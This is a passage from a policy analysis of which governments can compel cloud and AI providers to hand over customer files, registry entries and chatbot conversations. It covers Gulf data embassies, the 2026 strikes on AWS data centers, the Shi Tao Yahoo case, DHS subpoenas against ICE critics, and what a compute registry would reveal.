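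Saudi Arabia's commercial hubs would be more exposed to foreign demands for records than Estonia's data embassy. The Saudi regulator, CST, says it designed the extended and virtual models for major AI and cloud companies that want to host customers from around the world in the kingdom. Many of those companies are American or Chinese, and forming a Saudi subsidiary, as the virtual model requires, would not remove the parent company's control.

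The provider's home state could also make a promise. The United States, for example, might agree that its investigators would ask Kenya for any file in a Kenyan hub before serving a warrant on an American operator. No Gulf data embassy is known to have such a promise.

### How the March 2026 strikes spread data to more countries

War has since changed where much of the Gulf's data is stored. In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military. Later that month, the conflict disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain again.

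Amazon advised customers to move their work to unaffected regions, such as those in the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific, depending on their regulatory requirements, according to ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026). Those requirements were an obstacle because the Gulf states usually have strict rules about keeping customer data in the country. A company could obey them and risk losing all its data in the next attack, or keep a backup in London or Frankfurt and risk a heavy fine. The Central Bank of the UAE relaxed its rule within days. It gave banks short-term permission to move some data offshore, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf.

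The move became permanent for some customers. In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that an accident in one doesn't affect the others, but the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions from backups or from data that was still accessible.

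Each copy in a new country adds a government that can send police to a server. If the cloud company copied the Nairobi firm's files from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt, German authorities could seize them there, but the company's duty under a US warrant would stay the same. A copy in Virginia would let American police search the building where it was stored. It would also remove any doubt about whether a Section 702 directive covers the files, because they would no longer be stored only abroad.

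The Emirates would keep some power over the files after they left the country, because a prosecutor could still order the local subsidiary to retrieve them if its staff had access. All the governments that gained a claim to the files through the move would keep that claim unless the firm deleted the foreign copy after returning to Abu Dhabi.

The strikes have increased interest in data embassies, but they are also a reason not to put one in the Gulf. A legal guarantee from Bahrain does not help a customer whose only copy of its data was in a damaged building. A government that wanted both legal immunity and physical safety would need a second data embassy in another country, which would require a second agreement and trust in another host.

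### The Nairobi firm's records, provider by provider

The table shows what the firm would face with the US cloud in Abu Dhabi, the Chinese cloud in Riyadh, or a Gulf-owned operator in Abu Dhabi that runs its own systems on American chips. Registry entries are the firm's identity, its ownership details and the log of its chip use. The chatbot has its own rows because a separate American company holds its conversations, whichever cloud the firm chooses. For that company, the third column covers the employee's name, payments and logins.

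| Provider | Government | Registry entries or account records | Files or conversations | Who would be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud, Abu Dhabi | United States | Subpoena, section 2703(d) order or, for identity details, a national security letter | Warrant, or possibly a Section 702 directive | The company; it can tell the firm about a warrant or subpoena unless a judge forbids it, but never about a directive |
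| | China | No power over the company, but officers could pressure an employee in China who has access | The same | Perhaps only the employee |
| | Emirates | Prosecutor's order to the subsidiary | Prosecutor's order, with the attorney general's approval for communications, or seizure of the servers | The subsidiary; the firm probably not |
| Chinese cloud, Riyadh | United States | Subpoena or court order, if a US court has power over the parent or a US subsidiary controls the log | Warrant, on the same condition | The company; the firm unless a judge forbids it |
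| | China | Demand to headquarters under the National Intelligence Law | The same | Headquarters staff, who must keep it secret |
| | Saudi Arabia | Order from the Public Prosecution, with technical help from CST | Order from the Public Prosecution, or seizure | The local operation; the firm probably not |
| Gulf-owned operator, Abu Dhabi | United States | Request from BIS, backed by its control over chip supplies; a subpoena only if a US court has power over the operator | Warrant, only if a US court has power over the operator or an American contractor controls the files | The operator |
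| | China | No power over the operator, though a Chinese supplier's engineers might have access | The same | Perhaps only the engineers |
| | Emirates | Prosecutor's order, or an informal request if the state has a stake | The same, or seizure | The operator; the firm probably not |
| US chatbot company | United States | Subpoena or section 2703(d) order | Warrant, or possibly a Section 702 directive | The company; the employee on the same terms as the firm with the US cloud |
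| | China | No power over the company, but officers could pressure an employee in China who has access | The same | Perhaps only the employee |
| | Emirates or Saudi Arabia | Request to the company, which may refuse, or mutual legal assistance | Mutual legal assistance, unless the company has a local office or local copy | The company, and US officials if they handle the request |

The entries assume that each government has a case to pursue. An FBI agent might be unable to get records from the Gulf-owned operator through a court, but could ask BIS whether the firm's name appears in a license report, within the limits on sharing such information.

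The Emirates and Saudi Arabia can each demand the files and the log from all three cloud providers, but only within their own territory. They have less power to obtain the chatbot conversations. If the employee's company bought a business plan that stores conversations in the Emirates, though, an Emirati prosecutor could seek the local copy, which might be encrypted.

The choice of provider therefore depends on which government's demands worry the firm most. The Gulf-owned operator offers the best protection from an American warrant for the firm's files, but it is the least able to refuse its own government. The US cloud company is the most likely to challenge a demand, and an American judge would have to approve a criminal search. Neither choice keeps the registry entries from the US government, because the US company is subject to American courts and the Gulf operator needs American chips.

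### What data-embassy status would change

Now suppose Saudi Arabia enacts its draft law, approves Kenya as a designated foreign state, and approves the Chinese company's Saudi subsidiary to run a virtual hub. The firm's files stay on the same machines in Riyadh, but Kenyan law then applies to them.

| Government | Files before | Files in the virtual hub | Registry entries in the virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
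| Saudi Arabia | Order from the Public Prosecution, or seizure | Only under the exceptions for harmful acts and vital interests | Probably no change |
| China | Demand to headquarters | No change | No change |
| United States | Warrant, if a US court has power over the company | No change | No change |
| Kenya | Order to the firm, with little hold over the provider | Binding order to the provider, with Saudi help to enforce it | Probably no change |

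Saudi Arabia would give up much of its access, and Kenya would gain some. Kenyan police investigating the fraud in Mombasa could get a court order for the suspect's files in Riyadh without warning the firm. That might suit the victim, but it could worry a Kenyan company that had moved its files abroad to keep them from its own government.

The arrangement probably wouldn't cover the registry entries. The draft defines customer content as the software, text, images and other data that a customer or its users store, transmit or process in the hub. The firm's ownership chart and daily chip count are the provider's own records about the customer, so Saudi prosecutors could still demand them in the ordinary way. The Saudi state would also keep a register of all hubs and the foreign states linked to them, but the lawyers' accounts of the draft don't suggest that it would list individual customers.

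Embassy status would give a provider a slightly better argument in an American court. The provider could object that Saudi law had placed the files under Kenya's exclusive jurisdiction, so a US warrant would offend both governments. This would still be only a common-law comity argument, since neither Saudi Arabia nor Kenya has a data-access agreement with the United States. A Chinese officer would not have to consider the argument.

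An extended hub could even make an American demand easier to enforce. If the United States, as the guest country, signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, an American cloud company could run such a hub for its own subscribers, including the Nairobi firm. Saudi Arabia would have agreed to let American law govern the company's services, so if the company received a US warrant, it would find it harder to object that Saudi law forbade it to comply.

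## What governments have done with customer records

Governments have used customer records against political opponents, as critics of compelled access fear, as well as against criminals. China jailed a journalist with the help of Yahoo's account data, and US officials have demanded the identities of people who criticized immigration enforcement. Police have also used providers' records to stop a bomb plot and to catch a man who had abused dozens of boys. No government is publicly known to have used a registry of compute customers against a critic or a rival company, so fears about registries are based on how governments have used older kinds of records.

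### Yahoo and Shi Tao

On the night of 20 April 2004, Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, China, emailed notes on a Communist Party document to a contact abroad. The document warned Chinese media about the coming 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. He used a personal Yahoo account and the alias 198964, the date of the killings.

Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau sent Yahoo's Beijing office a written notice demanding the account's registration details, login times, IP addresses and relevant emails from the previous two months. The bureau issued the notice without a court order and listed the suspected crime as giving state secrets to foreigners. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American human rights group, published the notice in 2007.

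In April 2005 a court in Changsha convicted Shi. He received ten years in prison, according to an Associated Press report on China Digital Times. The verdict names Yahoo's Hong Kong company as the source of the account information, but that company only owned the website. Two mainland entities ran it from Beijing, and their legal teams reported directly to Yahoo's American parent company, according to the case summary on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The parent company confirmed that the Beijing team had given the data to state security.

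Yahoo's staff and the service were in China, so the bureau did not need to claim power over data abroad. The case shows what a government may do with a foreign company's records once it can compel local staff. Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data examined whether the Hong Kong company had broken local privacy law in his 2007 report, *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider*, and found no violation. According to the legal news service Out-Law, he reasoned that the Hong Kong company had no control over the disclosure because Yahoo had made it under threat of criminal penalties in China. In a comment reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner clears Yahoo! HK in Shi Tao case*, the writer Rebecca MacKinnon criticized Yahoo for choosing to host email in China in the first place.

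The families of Shi and another jailed writer, Wang Xiaoning, sued Yahoo in California. In November 2007 Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologized to Shi's mother at a congressional hearing. A week later the company settled on undisclosed terms and agreed to pay the families' legal costs. Shi left prison in 2013, after almost nine years.

### How login records can identify one person

The bureau asked for Shi's emails, but it could have found him without them. The verdict, parts of which appear in Administrative Appeals Board's *AAB 16 2007* and Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Re Yahoo! Holdings (Hong Kong) Limited* (2005), sets out the chain of evidence:

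1. The notes came from a particular Yahoo account.
2. Someone was using that account from a particular IP address at 11:32:17 p.m.
3. The address matched the telephone line of a newspaper office in Hunan.
4. Shi was working overtime in that office, alone.

None of these steps depends on the text of a message. An IP address often identifies only a household or an office, and using a café's network or a VPN can prevent investigators from tracing the user. But a cloud or AI account usually has a payment card too, and a bank can identify the cardholder. When investigators are trying to identify an anonymous writer, they already have the text, often because the writer published it, and need only a name. A low legal threshold for non-content records therefore matters a great deal to people who write anonymously.

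### Saudi agents inside Twitter

Saudi Arabia got private data about its critics by recruiting Twitter employees. This was infiltration, so it is not evidence of how governments use court orders or intelligence laws to compel disclosure.

Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters from 2013 to 2015, and his job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' identifying data (Collins, SCOTUSblog, 2026). He gave a Saudi official information about dissidents in exchange for $300,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice, in the wrong place (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides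 With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). The appeal did not concern whether he had acted as a Saudi agent.

Prosecutors accused a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests for data on at least 33 of them. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested. If the allegation is true, the Saudi state was using both official requests and a spy to pursue some of the same people. Limits on which employees can open an account might have stopped the spy, though stricter rules on legal orders would not have. Cloud and AI companies need the same limits on employee access.

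### US subpoenas for critics' accounts

The best-documented American cases concern critics of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS can issue administrative subpoenas and customs summonses without a judge's approval. It has historically used the subpoenas to investigate serious crimes like child trafficking (Reason, 2026). In February 2026 the New York Times reported that technology companies had received hundreds of these subpoenas in recent months for the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that tracked or criticized ICE (*DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism*, 2026).

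The digital rights group EFF keeps an incomplete list of demands DHS has made since early 2025. DHS withdrew the demand in nine of the 15 entries, usually after the user or the company objected. The company handed over data in three.

| User | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who attended a pro-Palestinian protest | Google | Google disclosed data in May 2025 |
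| Montco Community Watch, which documented immigration enforcement in Pennsylvania | Meta | DHS withdrew its summonses in January 2026 |
| A retired man in Philadelphia who emailed criticism to a government lawyer | Google | DHS withdrew its subpoena in February 2026 |
| A racial justice organization in Minnesota | PayPal and Venmo | The company disclosed data in March 2026 |
| "Tired_Thumb", who posted about an ICE officer | Reddit | DHS withdrew its summons in March 2026; a grand jury subpoena followed |
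| Georgia Fort, a journalist in Minnesota, and others | T-Mobile | T-Mobile disclosed data in April 2026, on the day of the demand |

DHS withdrew the Pennsylvania summonses only after both sides argued the case in court. It also promised not to issue new administrative demands about the same or similar activity, according to ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026). In the Philadelphia case, two DHS agents and a local police officer questioned the man at home about two weeks after he learned of the subpoena (ACLU's *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them*). There is no public evidence that Google's records led them there.

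When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withdraws a summons after being sued, the people who sued are protected, but the court doesn't issue a ruling that would protect others. The withdrawals suggest that DHS doubted it would win. In 2017, after Twitter sued over an attempt to identify one of its users, the department's inspector general found that customs officials were misusing the same summons power.

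One case directly concerns a foreigner abroad. On 4 February 2026, DHS sent Google a customs summons about a Canadian who lives in Canada and criticizes President Trump under a pseudonym. DHS asked for all records relating to his account, any location information, and five months of activity logs. According to ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), he had not entered the United States since 2015 and had imported and exported nothing in the period. His lawyers argue that the customs statute does not allow such a demand, and that the government can't use an administrative subpoena to get logs and location data. Google told him about the summons and had not complied when he sued in May. The docket for *Doe v. Mullin* (Gil, 2026) shows no ruling on the summons by mid-November.

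Prosecutors have since turned to grand jury subpoenas, which are more secret and generally harder to challenge. Prosecutors usually request them without a judge's oversight, according to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). In November four social media users sued to stop an inquiry called Investigation 18, in which prosecutors had sent at least 35 such subpoenas to companies including Bluesky, X and Meta. The government has until 14 December to respond, and the judge will hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

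ICE denies trying to suppress speech. A spokesperson said it investigates all credible threats to its employees and their families (Robinson 2026, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*). Some posts are harsh enough to make that explanation plausible. One plaintiff wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting (ABC News 2026, *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics*). But threats do not explain every case. When David Streever of Rochester, New York, sued over agents' visits prompted by his scathing email, the government did not argue that the email was a prosecutable threat (Joffe-Block 2026, *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices*). In September a federal judge found that the government's warnings had probably violated his right to free speech (Sundaram 2026, *An ICE critic's email prompted a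 visit to the man's NY home*). Governments also have sources other than providers, and agents had looked for Streever at a hotel he had listed with border officials.

### Crimes solved with the same kinds of record

Provider records have also helped solve serious crimes across borders. In 2017 Facebook reported to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material that boys were sending indecent pictures to what looked like a teenage girl's account. The report reached Britain's National Crime Agency, which traced the account to a man in Norfolk, David Wilson. He admitted 96 offenses against more than 50 boys, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The agency said it would not have caught him if Facebook had already encrypted messages end to end.

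In 2009, the NSA was using Section 702 to monitor the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it saw a message from an unknown person in the United States asking for help with explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report on Section 702. Critics say British investigators had already found the courier's email address, so an individual court order might also have worked. Even so, the case is good evidence that quick access to identity records can matter.

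Cybercrime investigators often start by identifying who rented a server. Roman Seleznev, a Russian, stole payment card numbers from American businesses. US agents obtained warrants for email accounts he had used to set up his operation, and messages in them helped connect it to him. In 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison for crimes that had cost banks and businesses about $169 million. The customer records that export controls now require could shorten this kind of search, unless the criminal rented through a front company.

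Such cases show that access can be valuable, but not how often it is. Britain's count of 368 arrests linked to its data-access agreement is more systematic, but it doesn't show how many of those arrests would have happened without the agreement.

### What a compute registry would add

A registry could show a government which organizations train AI models, roughly how large the models are, and who owns the organizations. Suppose the log in Abu Dhabi shows that the Nairobi firm kept 64 Nvidia H200 chips busy for 21 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would have performed about:

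64 × 0.4 × (989.5 × 10¹²) × (21 × 86,400) ≈ 4.6 × 10²² operations

Researchers estimate the computing needed to train a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N gives 120 × N² = 4.6 × 10²², so N is about 20 billion. An official could guess, without seeing the firm's files, that it had trained a model of about that size. At $3 per chip-hour, the official could also estimate the cost at about $97,000.

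The guess could be badly wrong, because the firm might have been adapting an existing model or running simulations unrelated to language. But a series of such logs would show when the firm started a large project, and the ownership records would show who owned it. A government could use this information to help a domestic competitor, or would want it for security reasons if it was worried about foreign AI development.

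Political dissidents are less likely to appear in a registry, because few of them rent dozens of chips. An exile news organization training a translation model might rent that many, and the owners' names in the registry could then expose its backers. The closest documented case is DHS's demand to PayPal and Venmo about the Minnesota organization, since payment records can reveal who supports a group, but a small donor who owns no part of an organization would not normally appear in its cloud account.

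### What an AI account would add

AI accounts are a greater danger to individuals. If Shi Tao had asked a chatbot to summarize the party document, his account would have held the text, his questions about it and perhaps his plans for publishing it, as well as his login address. An employee's prompts could reveal unreleased code or a negotiating position to a rival firm.

Governments have obtained chatbot conversations in child abuse and fraud investigations, but there is no public case of one using them to punish a dissident or help a competitor. A useful comparison is a 2006 dispute in which the US Justice Department demanded two months of users' searches from Google. It wanted them as evidence to defend an online pornography law, not to identify the people searching. Google resisted, and a judge excluded the queries from the subpoena, as Battelle (2006) reported in *Google Wins (For The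 Most Part) Against DOJ*. Several other companies had complied with similar demands.

| Use | Public evidence | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a political critic from account records | China did it; US officials have repeatedly tried | Shi Tao; the DHS subpoenas |
| Reading a criminal suspect's chatbot conversations | Yes | The US warrants for ChatGPT data |
| Reading a dissident's chatbot conversations | None | The Chinese demand for Shi Tao's emails |
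| Finding a group's backers through its cloud account | None | DHS's demand to PayPal and Venmo |
| Tracking a rival company's model training | None | The NSA's reported spying on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company |

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 named the Brazilian oil company Petrobras as a target of US surveillance, but they concerned covert collection rather than records that providers were ordered to hand over. The US government denied stealing trade secrets for American companies.

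### Whether access is too rare and too supervised to matter

Defenders of compelled access can point out that Microsoft reported giving US authorities content stored abroad from only 14 foreign organizations in two years. *Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) lists federal courts and grand juries that have also rejected the Trump administration's subpoenas, search warrants and indictments. Several of the people DHS tried to identify are still anonymous because they went to court.

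This argument is good for American warrants for content but much weaker for identity records, where a user often has to find a lawyer before any judge looks at the demand. A company can refuse an administrative subpoena until a court orders it to comply, but T-Mobile complied the same day. Low numbers also do little to reassure critics, since a government can frighten many people by identifying a few. The argument fails for China, where Shi had no independent court to turn to.

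The opposing argument is that secrecy and low standards make it impossible to know how governments use these records. EFF says DHS subpoenas usually come to light only when a user receives notice and sues, or when a company reports them. Companies often tell users about these demands, but not always, according to ACLU's *When the Government Demands Info About Your Online Accounts* (2026). Some court challenges are also secret. Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026) describes a brief that EFF and other groups filed in a sealed case.

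Notices, lawsuits and one Chinese verdict have revealed a good deal about what governments do with customer records. They establish that governments have used them for political purposes, but not how often. The known American cases probably overstate how often the Department of Homeland Security backs down, because people can't challenge a subpoena they never hear about.

Reddit appears to be the only company that publishes a separate count of DHS subpoenas. It received 21 in the second half of 2025, and EFF's list includes 11 Reddit accounts from that period that had posted criticism of ICE. If Google, Meta, OpenAI and the large cloud companies published the same figures, along with each customer's country, outsiders could judge how often American agencies use ordinary subpoenas against foreign critics, though demands under Section 702 or China's National Intelligence Law would remain hidden.
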